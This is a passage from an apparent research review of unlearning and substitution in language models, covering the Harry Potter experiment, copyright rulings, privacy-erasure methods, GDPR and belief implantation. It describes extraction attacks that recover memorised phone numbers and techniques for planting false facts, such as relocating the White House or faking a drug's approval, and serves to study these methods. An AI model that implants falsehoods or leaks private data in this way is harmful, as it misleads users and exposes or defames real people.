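For hazardous knowledge, the best evidence comes from Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025). *RippleBench* measures how far the damage from unlearning spreads. The researchers took 584 topics from the biology part of WMDP, found the 1,000 Wikipedia articles closest in meaning to each, and generated about 353,000 multiple-choice questions from these articles. They then tested Llama 3 8B after each of eight unlearning methods. Accuracy always fell most on topics close to the target, and in nearly all cases it recovered with distance. The pattern varied by method,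 and two methods did steep damage at every distance. The researchers also tried two methods on other models, and each method's pattern was nearly identical across models.

Accuracy on questions about the nearest topics nonetheless stayed well above accuracy on the original WMDP questions. The methods had damaged some harmless biology knowledge without removing everything close to the target. Rinberg and colleagues think some damage to other knowledge is unavoidable in this field, because a model can rebuild a dangerous capability from harmless pieces of knowledge, and removing the capability completely would mean removing those pieces too.

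None of the eight methods used substitution, and the researchers studied only one hazardous field, so it is an inference that false answers would spread in the same way. This seems reasonable, since a false statement about how a virus behaves must either agree with the rest of virology or contradict it. The number of neighbours also depends on the topic. For influenza, the 400th closest article may still be relevant, but for the Hadza people of Tanzania, the 50th may already be off the subject. That difference partly reflects how much Wikipedia covers each topic, but a model trained on the web has probably learned from equally uneven coverage.

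## Copyrighted fiction and creative works

The facts in a novel depend mostly on one another, so teaching a model false answers about the plot leaves most of its other knowledge unchanged. The idea of substitution also began with fiction, in the Harry Potter experiment of 2023. But copyright owners usually object to copying of the text, and a model that gives false answers about a story could still recite pages of it.

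### The Harry Potter experiment

Eldan and Russinovich wanted Llama 2 7B to behave as if it had never been trained on the Harry Potter novels. For every word in the books, they asked what a model not trained on them would have predicted next, and called this the *generic prediction*. For example, such a model might continue "Harry Potter studies" with "art" instead of "magic".

"Who's Harry Potter?" reports that simply penalising correct predictions did not work well. If the text reads "Hello. My name is Harry", the penalty mostly damages the model's grasp of the phrase "my name is". When the model names Harry's best friends, it gives nearly all the probability to Ron or Hermione, so lowering the probability of "Ron" just makes "Hermione" the most likely answer.

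They had no model that hadn't read the books, so they estimated its predictions by combining two techniques. One was to train a copy of the model further on the books. This *reinforced model* completes "His best friends were" with Ron and Hermione even if nothing else in the prompt suggests Harry Potter. Words that score higher in the reinforced model than in the original probably come from the books, so the researchers marked them down:

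$$v_{\text{generic}}=v_{\text{baseline}}-\alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(v_{\text{reinforced}}-v_{\text{baseline}}\big)$$

Each $v$ is the list of scores a model gives to the possible next words. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and $\alpha$ was 5. Suppose "magic" scores 10 in the original model and 11 in the reinforced one. Its new score is 10 − 5 × 1 = 5. If "art" scores 7 in both, it stays at 7 and becomes the prediction.

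This fails when the original model already gives a word a probability near 1, because further training hardly raises the score. It also backfires if the original model's top prediction is "Ron" and the reinforced model's is "Hermione", because the formula then lowers only the score of "Hermione" and "Ron" becomes more likely than before.

The other technique was to replace expressions peculiar to the books with ordinary equivalents. GPT-4 read random passages, listed these expressions and suggested a replacement for each, producing about 1,500 entries. Hogwarts became "Mystic Academy", Quidditch became "Skyball" and Ron became "Tom". The researchers made these replacements in the text and recorded what the original model predicted at each point.

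They then trained the model to make those predictions when reading the original text, with the real names still in it. They wanted to break the link between Harry Potter and magic. Renaming Harry inside the model would not have been enough, because a user could swap the names back.

The new names caused contradictions. For example, a sentence in which Harry introduces himself would have taught the model that he says "my name is Jon". This is an early case of knowledge conflict. The researchers reduced these contradictions by ignoring repeats of a name within a block of text and by making the replacement less likely once the real name had appeared.

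The final method applied the reinforced model's correction to the predictions from the renamed text and used the highest-scoring word at each point as the training target. Eldan and Russinovich say the method took about one GPU-hour, though they also mention half an hour on four GPUs, which is two GPU-hours.

### What the model forgot

The main *familiarity score* came from 300 prompts based on passages in the books. GPT-4 judged whether each completion showed knowledge of the books, and explicit details counted five times as much as unprompted mentions of wizardry. Because GPT-4 was not very accurate, the researchers checked the final completions by hand. A second score measured the probability the model gave to words specific to the books, using adapted versions of 30 of these prompts. This score fell from 0.244 to 0.006.

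The other columns in this table are scores on standard tests of science questions (ARC-Challenge) and common sense (HellaSwag and WinoGrande).

| Llama 2 7B | Familiarity | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.290 | 0.440 | 0.577 | 0.663 |
| After 20 training steps | 0.040 | 0.431 | 0.569 | 0.676 |
| After 120 training steps | 0.007 | 0.414 | 0.557 | 0.657 |
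| Replacement names only | Same as the full method | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.61 |

Most of the forgetting happened in the first 20 steps, and the damage to general ability was small. The last row comes from an ablation, a test that leaves out part of a method to see what that part contributes. Using only the replacement names could produce the same forgetting, but did more damage to general ability. Using only the reinforced model reduced familiarity much less, and had no effect on basic prompts such as the one about Harry's best friends.

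The model still listed Hogwarts among famous fictional schools and retained the insult "Mudblood". Eldan and Russinovich considered these leaks minor because people could know such things without reading the books. They published the model so that others could look for more leaks. Hu and colleagues later brought Hermione's name back by briefly training the model on text that never mentions her.

Eldan and Russinovich also warn that the books' many distinctive names may have made unlearning easier. The method would have much less to replace in a realistic novel whose characters have ordinary names. GPT-4 already knew the Harry Potter books, which may have helped it pick out names and propose replacements, although early tests suggested that it could also find distinctive terms in unfamiliar texts.

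### True questions about an invented world

Fiction looks suitable for substitution because changing a story's details usually doesn't misstate facts about the real world. For example, replacing the Knight Bus that wizards call for in London with the "Magic Express" doesn't misinform anyone about a real bus.

But people also ask factual questions about books, such as who wrote them, what happens in them and which later books they influenced. When asked who Harry Potter is, the unlearned model generated "Harry Potter is a British actor, writer, and director". Someone who had never heard of the books might well believe this false statement about the real world. Other outputs described Snape as a character from *The Fresh Prince of Bel-Air*, a real television comedy, and credited "Hogwarts School for Magic" to a "Harry Hex" series by Sarah Pinborough, a real novelist who wrote no such series.

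The choice of training text may have contributed to these errors. The forget set contained 2.1 million tokens (words or word fragments) from the novels, and another million from computer-generated discussions, blog posts and encyclopedia-style entries about them, so the model was also being trained to forget facts about the books. Eldan and Russinovich expected it might forget the Wikipedia article too, and assumed further training on related material would restore such knowledge. Such training now looks risky, because Hu and colleagues found that general facts about the main characters could bring back much of a memorised passage.

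These errors may also reduce an author's sales. A reader who asks where Hogwarts comes from and is told the "Harry Hex" series is less likely to buy the right book.

### Expression and facts about a work

Copyright protects the way an author expresses something, but not facts about the work, such as who wrote it or when it appeared. A model that recites a chapter reproduces protected expression. Plot summaries are harder to classify. A sentence or two is normally harmless, but a long scene-by-scene retelling may take too much of the book's expression. Some courts also protect distinctive characters.

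A similar distinction appears in the first case on generative AI to reach the European Union's highest court. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, sued Google over Gemini chatbot answers that drew on its news articles. Szpunar (2026) advised the court in November in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*. Rijo (2026) summarises the opinion in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*: an answer can infringe if it lets people skip the article, but the facts remain free to use. The case concerns a special right of press publishers rather than copyright in novels, and the court doesn't have to follow the advice.

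Judged by this distinction, the Harry Potter experiment mostly measured the wrong thing. Its two familiarity scores measure whether the model used names and details from the books, not how much of the novels' text it could recite. The method also concentrates on distinctive names, but a page of the novel with every name changed would still be mostly the author's words. A rights holder would want to know whether the model can continue a passage from its opening line, and how closely the continuation matches the original.

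### GEMA v OpenAI

A German court decided a case about this kind of copying on 11 November 2025. GEMA, a society that manages music rights, had sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. The parties agreed that the lyrics had been in the training data. With online search switched off, GEMA's lawyers asked ChatGPT simple questions, such as what a song's lyrics were, and it reproduced large parts of the lyrics.

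The Regional Court of Munich I (LG München I) mostly ruled for GEMA. Its judgment, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), treats memorised lyrics in a model as a reproduction under copyright law. It is enough that the text is fixed somewhere in the model and that people can make it visible indirectly, even if nobody can point to a separate file or a particular group of parameters. According to a translation in *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Taylor Wessing, the court also considered it irrelevant whether the model stores the text or, as OpenAI argued, only reflects patterns learned from it.

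OpenAI relied on an exception for text and data mining, which allows copying for automated analysis. Meese (2025) explains in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* that the court accepted that the exception covers copies made while preparing training data, but not the training itself. In the court's view, mining means extracting information about language, whereas these models had memorized entire lyrics.

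LG München I also found that the chatbot's answers infringed copyright, even where much of the text was invented. For the song "36 Grad", the chatbot gave the 25-word chorus correctly and then made up the first verse. For "Männer", it gave the first four lines correctly, 15 words in all, along with invented text. Both answers infringed because the original elements remained recognisable. The test depends on the creative details taken, not on the overall impression.

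Substitution can leave part of a copyrighted work intact. A model that replaces a song's verses but keeps its chorus still infringes. Researchers often report average overlap with the original text, which could be low even if the model still reproduces one protected passage in full.

The court ordered OpenAI not to reproduce the lyrics in its models or in their answers, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. OpenAI had said that training a new model takes six months, but the court refused to give it extra time, noting that more than a year had passed since GEMA's warning letter and that OpenAI could buy a licence. As of May 2026, the official text listed an appeal at the Higher Regional Court in Munich, but no decision.

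The same Munich court ruled against the music generator Suno in July 2026. Rath (2026), in *Klage der Gema*, reports that Suno must pay damages. The court again treated memorisation in the model as copying. *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), in the journalists' union publication The Freelance, reports that the court compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which loses some detail but is still a copy. The court also held that copying songs for training in the United States was an infringement in itself. If that view prevails, making a model forget a work would not cancel liability for having trained on it. In September 2026, Suno could still appeal.

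The Munich judges declined to ask the European Union's highest court, the Court of Justice, for guidance in the OpenAI case, partly because they expected it to address AI training in the Like Company case. Szpunar has since advised the court to leave the training questions unanswered. The court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), explains that there is no evidence that Google used the publisher's articles to train its models. European law on memorised text may therefore remain unsettled for some time.

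### Getty Images v Stability AI

A week before the OpenAI judgment, the High Court in London reached a different result. Getty Images, a picture agency, had sued Stability AI over its image generator, Stable Diffusion. The court held that the model was not an "infringing copy" of Getty's pictures, because its weights had never stored them. One of the training datasets took up about 220 terabytes, roughly 64,000 times the 3.44 gigabytes of the weights.

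The model is too small to contain all the pictures, but it could still contain a few. The judge accepted that image generators can memorise material that appears very often in the training data, such as watermarks. But Getty had neither claimed nor proved that the model had memorised any of the works in the case.

The Freelance describes the Suno ruling as a direct contradiction of the Getty judgment. Taylor Wessing, writing before the Suno ruling, thought the OpenAI and Getty cases differed mainly in their evidence, because GEMA could show lyrics coming out of the model and Getty had no comparable pictures. That seems the better reading of those two cases, although the courts also give different descriptions of what a model learns. Getty took the case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

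The English judge relied on an earlier case about a memory chip, which counted as an infringing copy only while it held the copied data. By that reasoning, a model that had memorised a novel would stop being an infringing copy if it really lost the text, but not if it had only learned to give different answers, because it would still contain the novel.

Neither court had to decide how difficult the text must be to recover before it no longer counts as being in the model. The Munich court relied on simple questions, and a model trained on good substitutes might pass that test. But the court's legal standard is whether people can make the text visible indirectly, which could include technical methods. If an expert can recover a song by retraining the model for an hour, a claimant could argue that the song was still there, and the developer could reply that the retraining recreated it.

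Methods that only change outputs may fare better under American law. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, decided in California in June 2025, authors sued Meta for training its Llama models on their books. The judge considered recitation of the books only as evidence of harm to their market, and did not ask whether the weights were copies. Meta had trained its models not to output memorised text, and even with prompts designed to extract it, the authors' expert never obtained more than 50 words and punctuation marks from a book. The authors lost, mainly because they hadn't shown that the market for their books had suffered.

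Fifty words is more than three times the length of the "Männer" lines that the Munich court protected. A song is much shorter than a book, so the same number of words can make up a large part of it. Still, a developer who reduced copying enough to satisfy an American court might not satisfy a German one.

### Invented words under a real author's name

GEMA also asked the Munich court to stop OpenAI from crediting the altered lyrics to the songwriters. The court dismissed this claim, partly because the chatbot had credited the performers rather than the songwriters for two of the songs. For the other songs, GEMA relied on the general right of personality, which in German law can protect people from having someone else's work passed off as theirs. But the court had already found that the altered lyrics were adaptations of the songwriters' own work. It added that the false credits affected only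 the songwriters' professional lives, and not seriously.

GEMA also relied on an author's right to decide how a work is credited. The court saw no need for a separate order under this right, because it had already banned the altered lyrics. Such an order would matter if the songwriters had to tolerate the altered versions, for example because they had licensed them.

Developers should not take this dismissal as permission to attribute invented text to real authors. Suppose a model answers a request for the lyrics of "Männer" with an entirely new song and credits it to Herbert Grönemeyer, who wrote the original. A copyright claim would be weak because none of the protected text remains. But the new song would not be an adaptation of his work, so one of the court's main reasons for rejecting the attribution claim would not apply. A substitute that copies less is therefore more likely to look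 like someone else's work under the author's name. Grönemeyer might still lose the attribution claim if the effect on him was minor, but developers would face a new risk.

Publishers in the United States can make a similar complaint under trademark law. When *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, it alleged that their chatbots had credited it with articles it never published, and it included a trademark claim over inaccurate writing that appeared under its name. Such a claim doesn't require the chatbot to have copied anything.

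Attribution is easy to overlook when designing substitutes. The Harry Potter experiment tested whether the model still knew the books, but not whether it attributed made-up material to real people. The researchers could have checked every reply that named a real author, performer or publisher, and rejected any that credited these people or companies with something they had not made.

### What a rights holder can expect

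If a publisher wants a chatbot to stop reciting a novel, substitution can probably reduce the copying that ordinary users see, and it costs far less than training a new model. Less visible copying may help limit harm to sales, but it doesn't prove that the text has left the weights. A court that follows the Munich reasoning could still find a copy there if the model produces the text again. Substitution also has no effect on text that a chatbot fetches from the web while answering, as Gemini does with news articles.

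A developer could avoid some of the damage by choosing a narrower target, with passages from the novel in the forget set and its title, author, publication date and a short summary in the retain set. The Harry Potter experiment put much of this general information in the forget set instead. Separating the two sets may still be difficult, because names and events from the books appear in both.

Substitution is not always the best response to a request about a work. If a user asks for a song's lyrics, the chatbot can say that it can't reproduce them and describe what the song is about. This answer is true and copies nothing, whereas invented lyrics would mislead the user and credit the songwriter with words they did not write.

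Replacing knowledge works well in creative writing because the user has asked for something invented. If a user begins a story about a boy with a scar who walks into a castle, it would be unhelpful for the chatbot to refuse to continue. It can write about a talking cat and a dragon instead of Ron and Hermione.

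## Personal information

Users who ask for someone's phone number or date of birth expect a true answer, unlike users who ask for a story. A false answer can harm both the user and the person it describes, and how much depends on the kind of information.

### Identifiers and biographies

An identifier such as a phone number or bank account number can change without affecting much else. But the facts in a biography depend on one another, which may be why substitution damaged neighbouring facts so much in the experiment on 200 public figures.

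Identifiers are also easier to find. In 2023, someone asked OpenAI for a copy of all the personal data about them in its training data, and later complained to the Dutch privacy authority about the response. The case passed to Ireland, where OpenAI has its European office. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution for the Purpose of EDPB Guidelines 06/2022* (2025) summarises the company's explanation. OpenAI said it could search its training data for a specific identifier, such as an email address, and had not found this person's. But it had no index linking the data to individuals, so it couldn't find everything the data contained about this person. OpenAI agreed to filter the person's verified details out of future training runs. The record mentions no change to existing models.

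A developer can therefore write a fairly complete forget set for a phone number, but will probably miss something when writing one for a biography.

### Proactive Privacy Amnesia

Kuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive Privacy Amnesia for Large Language Models*, combined suppression with substitution to protect phone numbers and addresses. Some tokens in a phone number are hard to predict, but once they are in place, the next ones follow almost automatically. Making the model forget one such token may be enough to stop it from reciting the number. The method has three steps:

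1. Find the token on which the memory most depends.
2. Train the model to become worse at predicting that token, leaving the rest of the number alone.
3. Train the model in the ordinary way to give a made-up number for the same person. This is meant to repair the damage done by the forgetting.

The second and third steps are repeated for each person in turn. To find the key token, the researchers calculate a *memorization factor* for each token:

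$$D_k=\frac{H_k-H_{k+1}}{H_k}$$

$H_k$ is the model's loss on token $k$, which is high when the model predicts that token badly. If the loss is 2.0 on one digit and 0.1 on the next, the first digit's factor is (2.0 - 0.1) / 2.0 = 0.95. This digit is hard to guess but makes the next one nearly certain. The token with the highest factor is the key token. In one phone number, it was the first digit after the area code.

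Kuo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on emails from the energy company Enron. They tried to extract the phone numbers of 468 people and the addresses of 790, using rephrased questions, standard templates and prompts optimised with access to the model. The table shows averages over these three attacks. The scores appear to be totals, which would mean the attacks recovered about 67 of the 468 phone numbers without a defence. The address score gives partial credit for details such as the right street or region. GPT-4o gave a grade from 1 to 10 to the emails each model wrote.

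| Llama 2 7B after | Phone numbers recovered | Email quality | Address risk score | Email quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the emails only | 66.7 | 5.0 | 60.8 | 5.0 |
| Training on an empty reply, such as "I don't know" | 53.3 | 5.7 | 59.2 | 5.2 |
| Training on made-up values only | 20.2 | 5.2 | 9.9 | 5.1 |
| Gradient ascent on the whole value | 0 | 1.1 | 2.9 | 1.0 |
| Proactive Privacy Amnesia | 0 | 5.2 | 7.3 | 3.6 |

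Training on made-up phone numbers alone prevented most of the leaks but left about 20 numbers exposed. Adding the forgetting step stopped those leaks too. AltPO likewise barely worked without its penalty on the true answer. Forgetting the key token without implanting anything also stopped every leak, but it badly damaged the model's language. The model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts ordinary text, was 298 instead of 16.

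Finding the right token matters less than the method's design suggests. When the researchers made the model forget the entire phone number and then implanted a false one, almost nothing leaked and the perplexity was about the same. But always forgetting the first token, which requires no analysis, left about 25 numbers exposed.

The zero in the table applies to attackers who know only a person's name. The researchers also tested attackers who already knew the number up to and including the key digit. These attackers recovered about 10 numbers after the full method and 69 after training on made-up values alone, so the remaining digits were still in the model. This attack is plausible because someone who knows where a person lives can often guess the area code. If the key digit comes right after the area code, the attacker has only ten digits to try, but would still have to work out which of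 the resulting numbers was real.

### Why addresses are harder

The full method was not clearly better than plain substitution for addresses. It reduced the risk score to 7.3, compared with 9.9 for made-up addresses alone, but email quality fell to 3.6, while substitution kept it at 5.1. A developer might reasonably prefer the simpler method. Neither risk score necessarily indicates a leak, since Llama 2 scored 16.0 before the researchers trained it on the emails, probably by guessing the right region.

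Kuo and colleagues think that addresses are hard to substitute because their parts depend on context. In a variant of the method, they replaced only the key token with another one. This worked well for phone numbers, where any digit can replace another. But in one address the key token was "Su", the beginning of "Suite", and replacing it with an arbitrary token produces text that no longer makes sense as an address. Changing a single part may also leave the rest of the real address visible.

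The words in an address also have other uses, so a model that learns not to write "City" after "New York" will make mistakes in many sentences that have nothing to do with anyone's home. Making the model forget more tokens per address lowered the risk, but forgetting too many damaged its general performance.

Replacing the whole address avoids the broken grammar, and the low risk score for made-up addresses suggests it can work. But members of a household share an address, so changing it for one person can contradict the model's information about the others.

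### Whiteout

*Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout* (Ha, Bhaskar et al., October 2026) presents a substitution method designed to avoid harming other people. It covers home addresses, email addresses and dates of birth, but not phone numbers.

Whiteout chooses one false value for each request. It builds a false address by combining common street names and house numbers with real cities, then uses postal address checkers to confirm that the address doesn't exist. False email addresses use invalid domains, so messages to them reach nobody. A false date of birth is a random date, which Ha and colleagues consider nearly harmless because many people share each birthday. The model being changed writes about ten differently worded statements of the false value, then undergoes ordinary fine-tuning on them. Reasoning models also need made-up reasoning steps that lead to the false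 value.

There is no separate forgetting step. Ha and colleagues argue that none is necessary because the probabilities of all possible answers add up to one. If the false date has a probability of 0.99, the true date can have at most 0.01. The argument holds only once training has made the false answer dominant. In the Enron experiment, training on made-up numbers apparently didn't make them dominant for everyone.

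The researchers tested Whiteout on 21 real public figures and 29 invented people. None of the six open models, which had 3 to 20 billion parameters, revealed a protected detail when asked directly or indirectly. Scores on reasoning tests stayed about the same, even with 500 requests on the three models tested at that scale. Whiteout also hid the birthdays of four public figures and the addresses of two public buildings in OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, for about $0.14 per request.

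These results are impressive, but the comparison with other methods is less so. The researchers ran refusal training and suppression without a retain set, which these methods normally need to prevent damage to the model. Both methods protected the details just as well but did much more damage. On one model, refusal training reduced a score for physical common sense from 0.71 to 0.02.

Whiteout also resisted retraining. After the researchers retrained a model on the true details of four protected people, it still didn't reveal those of the fifth. However, Deeb and Roger used far more retraining data. The models also didn't reliably know many of the email and home addresses, so the researchers had first added these by fine-tuning, and knowledge learned this way may be easier to remove. They didn't test whether attackers could find an address through someone else, for example by asking where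 a known neighbour lives.

The precautions to protect other people also have a gap. More than 80% of the models' replies matched the planted value exactly. The rest looked plausible, and the researchers checked their format but did not report checking whether the addresses existed. Some of those replies could therefore contain a stranger's real address.

The same technique can falsify public facts. With five training samples, the researchers trained two open models to place the White House in Salt Lake City and the start of the First World War in 1873. OpenAI's fine-tuning service rejected some such changes, including one to the White House address. Ha and colleagues propose that only people who have proved their identity should be able to change facts about themselves. That would stop strangers from tampering, but a politician could still ask to have an inconvenient fact replaced.

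### What European law requires

Article 5(1)(d) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. Companies must take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data. Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate data about them corrected, which is called *rectification*.

Article 17, the right to erasure, applies only on certain grounds, for example if a company no longer needs the data, has processed it unlawfully or relied on consent that the person has withdrawn. It also has exceptions, including one for freedom of expression and information. *What Should LLMs Forget* reports that Google approves at most 34% of requests to remove search results in categories such as political and professional information, but between 48% and 97% in categories such as addresses. Someone who wants a chatbot to stop giving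 out their address therefore probably has a stronger case than someone who wants it to forget their career.

A developer can use substitution to rectify personal data, for example by training a model that gives the wrong date of birth to give the right one. *Models in the dark* (Grasshoff, Hansen et al., 2026) describes rectification in a model as erasing the old data and then teaching the new. The same technique can replace a true date with a false one, but the model then links a real name to a false date, and that link may itself be inaccurate personal data.

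Jansen argues in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* that whether an invented statement counts as personal data depends on whether it appears factual or fictional. If that is right, the accuracy rule applies more clearly to a substitute the more plausible it is, and researchers try to make substitutes as plausible as possible. A person who asked for a false date would be unlikely to complain about it, and a company could argue that the date serves its purpose of hiding the real one. It's unclear whether a regulator would accept that argument.

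It's also unclear whether substitution counts as erasure. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national privacy authorities. Its *2025 Coordinated Enforcement Action Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) summarises an investigation by 32 authorities that received answers from 764 organisations. It deals with organisations' data in general rather than with language models. Many organisations respond to deletion requests by anonymising personal data, which can be acceptable if nobody can link what remains to the person. But some only mask part of the data or replace names with codes, which doesn't meet the GDPR's requirements for deletion.

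Replacing a person's birthday with a false one does not make the data anonymous, because their name is still attached. It might erase the true birthday, but only if nobody can recover it. Some organisations overwrite personal data in back-ups with random characters, which the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) lists as good practice. A random string contains no information about the person, so it can't be a false statement about them.

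The board had already addressed AI models in its Opinion 28/2024, which was the first Europe-wide framework on the subject, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). Grasshoff and colleagues quote the board's warning that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, even if the developer did not design the model to produce information about people. *What Should LLMs Forget* explains that a company therefore has to assess whether anyone could extract personal data by means that people are reasonably likely to use. The Hamburg and Danish authorities have taken a different view, that language models learn statistical relationships between tokens and don't store personal data in their weights.

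Under the EDPB's test, attacks on the model matter as much as its ordinary answers. Proactive Privacy Amnesia would do well if regulators considered only attackers who know a name, but worse if they thought people were likely to guess the first few digits.

Legal scholars and regulators also disagree about how much a company must do to erase personal data. Grasshoff and colleagues cite an argument that people can demand full retraining, because no other method offers a proven guarantee. But they also cite guidance from CNIL, the French data protection authority, which accepts that a company may in principle refuse because retraining costs so much. They add that filtering the model's output isn't erasure, because the data stays in place.

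Copies of a model create another difficulty. Grasshoff and colleagues use the term "models in the dark" for hard-to-trace versions that other companies have built from an original model. Adding a substitute to the original doesn't change copies made earlier, so they may still give the true value. Copies made later may contain the false value, and their developers might not know it is false.

### The complaints against OpenAI

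The Austrian privacy group noyb has filed two complaints with European regulators about false statements by ChatGPT. In April 2024, it complained on behalf of an unnamed public figure, whom Fortune (2024) identified as noyb's founder, Max Schrems. He had asked ChatGPT for his date of birth. BusinessWorld's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT targeted in Austrian privacy complaint* reports that the chatbot repeatedly gave wrong answers instead of telling him it didn't have the information.

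According to the complaint, OpenAI told Schrems that it couldn't stop the wrong date from appearing. noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024) also criticises the company for not saying where the date came from. The Whiteout results make OpenAI's claim harder to defend now, since about ten training samples can change the date a model gives for a person. They don't show that a company could handle millions of correction requests, since the largest test involved 500.

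noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, a page that tracks the case, shows how slowly it has moved. The Austrian authority tried to settle the matter, then decided in September 2024 that the case did not belong to it alone. The Irish Data Protection Commission passed it to a complaint-handling unit in January 2025. The page still listed the case as pending 19 months after the complaint.

The other complaint concerns Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who is not a public figure. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it replied that he had murdered two of his sons, had tried to kill the third and was serving 21 years in prison. Nobody had accused him of a crime. According to noyb (2025), however, the reply correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children, and was nearly right about the age difference between his sons. These true details made the story more believable and made it clearer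 that it was about him.

noyb asked the Norwegian authority to order OpenAI to delete the false output and fine-tune the model so that its answers about Holmen are accurate. Replacing the murder story with an invented but harmless career would not meet that request. OpenAI had since added web search to ChatGPT, which noyb accepts may make the story less likely to reappear.

The noyb page for this case shows that the Irish commission had become the lead authority by June 2025. The complaint was still with the commission in October 2026, when Jansen wrote about it.

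Few decisions indicate how either complaint will end. Italy fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024 over several privacy violations, but a court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026. The Cross-Border Data Forum notes that this was the only final decision in Europe about the period when ChatGPT was launched. A developer who uses substitution today therefore can't rely on a settled interpretation of the accuracy rule.

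### Who a false answer can hurt

Replacing a phone number with a false one can harm a stranger who owns the false number. If half of the possible numbers in an area code are in use, replacing all 468 of the Enron phone numbers at random would produce about 234 that belong to other people. Most of those people might never receive a call, but the people most likely to ask for protection include those who are being harassed, and their harassers could end up calling a stranger. The risk is more serious with home addresses, which is why Ha and colleagues check that their replacement addresses don't exist. Developers could similarly replace American phone numbers with ones reserved for fiction, although anyone who recognised such a number would know it was false.

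A false biography is more likely to hurt the person it describes. Magnussen and Böhme's *Personal Data Accuracy is a Blind Spot in LLM Privacy Research* describes what happened to Martin Bernklau, a German court reporter. In August 2024, Microsoft's Bing Copilot generated false claims that he had been charged with child abuse and had confessed, and that he was a con man who preyed on widows. It also gave out his phone number and home address. Bernklau had reported on these crimes, and the chatbot attributed them to him. ChatGPT similarly listed Brian Hood, an Australian who had exposed a bribery scandal, among the people convicted in it.

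Unlearning did not cause any of these errors, but careless substitution could produce similar ones. WHP+ reuses passages about other people under the target's name, so the model could learn to attribute someone else's criminal record to the target. A developer could exclude such passages, but even an ordinary detail can do damage if it is false. For example, if the model names the wrong employer, the target might appear to have lied on a job application.

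### Placeholders and refusals

Unlike an invented value, a refusal avoids both harms, because it doesn't give out a stranger's number or make a false claim about anyone. A placeholder with no link to a real person, such as a row of asterisks in place of the phone number, also avoids both. The user loses very little when an identifier is withheld, since few people have a good reason to get a private individual's home address from a chatbot.

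A developer can make the model decline to give anyone's private phone number or home address, so that a refusal doesn't reveal who has asked for protection. GPT-4o-mini already had similar safeguards, so Ha and colleagues had to use public buildings to test addresses on it.

The more serious weakness is that a refusal may leave the number in the model. In the Enron experiment, training on an empty reply was the least effective defence for phone numbers, and attackers still recovered about 53 of them. Honest unlearning would require the developer to remove the knowledge before teaching the model to say it doesn't know. A developer could attempt this by making the model forget the key digit, as Kuo and colleagues do, and then training it on a refusal instead of a made-up number. Their main experiments didn't include this combination, so it isn't known whether a refusal would repair the damage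 from forgetting as well as a false number does.

Refusing to discuss a person at all can also harm that person. After Bernklau complained, Microsoft's chatbot blocked his name completely. That stopped the false accusations but could also keep readers and employers from finding his work. Magnussen and Böhme recommend that a model refuse to answer questions about people when it is uncertain, and suggest that developers could train models to do so for people who aren't famous. They also warn that giving no information about someone takes away that person's control over how others see them.

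For biographies, a developer should therefore keep refusals as narrow as possible, so that the model can decline to discuss a disputed accusation and still describe the person's published work. If the person has supplied a correction and the developer has checked it, the developer can train the model on the correction instead of a refusal. Bernklau needed the chatbot to replace its claim that he had committed crimes with the fact that he had reported on them as a journalist, not with an invented profession.

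## Factual claims

As in Bernklau's case, a false claim about science, politics or medicine often has a true replacement, and substituting it corrects the error.

Some claims that a model produces were never true. *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models* (Raza, Qureshi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the claim that vaccines cause autism. A developer can train the model to answer instead that large studies have found no link. This answer is consistent with the rest of medicine, and a parent who relies on it is better off.

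Other claims used to be true. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that names Tom Wolf as the governor of Pennsylvania in 2024, when Josh Shapiro held the office. The paper distinguishes this from confabulation, in which a model names someone who was never governor. The developer has to replace Wolf with Shapiro in answers about 2024 without changing answers about 2020, when Wolf was governor.

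Finally, someone may want a model to forget a true claim. Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, won a controversial approval in the United States and later came off the market. If an investor wanted chatbots to stop saying this, any account that replaced it would be false. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on one such account, in which the drug had strong trial results and unanimous approval.

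Correction and falsification use the same techniques, so experiments with false facts also help to show how well a correction would hold.

### How deeply a model learns a claim

In their study from October 2025, Slocum and colleagues measured *belief depth*, meaning how closely an implanted claim behaves like knowledge from the model's original training. They used three tests:

- **Generality:** the model should use the claim even when the question doesn't mention it. A model trained to say that cakes bake at 450 °F had to write code for a smart oven, explain safety rules in commercial bakeries and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget.
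- **Robustness:** the model should keep to the claim under pressure. The researchers told it that it had just been trained on something false, asked it to find the error in a text that supported the claim, and had a second model argue against the claim for four turns.
- **Internal representation:** the model's activations for the claim should resemble those for true statements, as judged by a probe.

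Researchers implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, usually one at a time, and compared prompting, mechanistic editing and synthetic document finetuning. For prompting, Claude wrote 20 persuasive instructions and the researchers kept the most effective one. For mechanistic editing, they used AlphaEdit, which changes selected weights to link a subject to a new answer.

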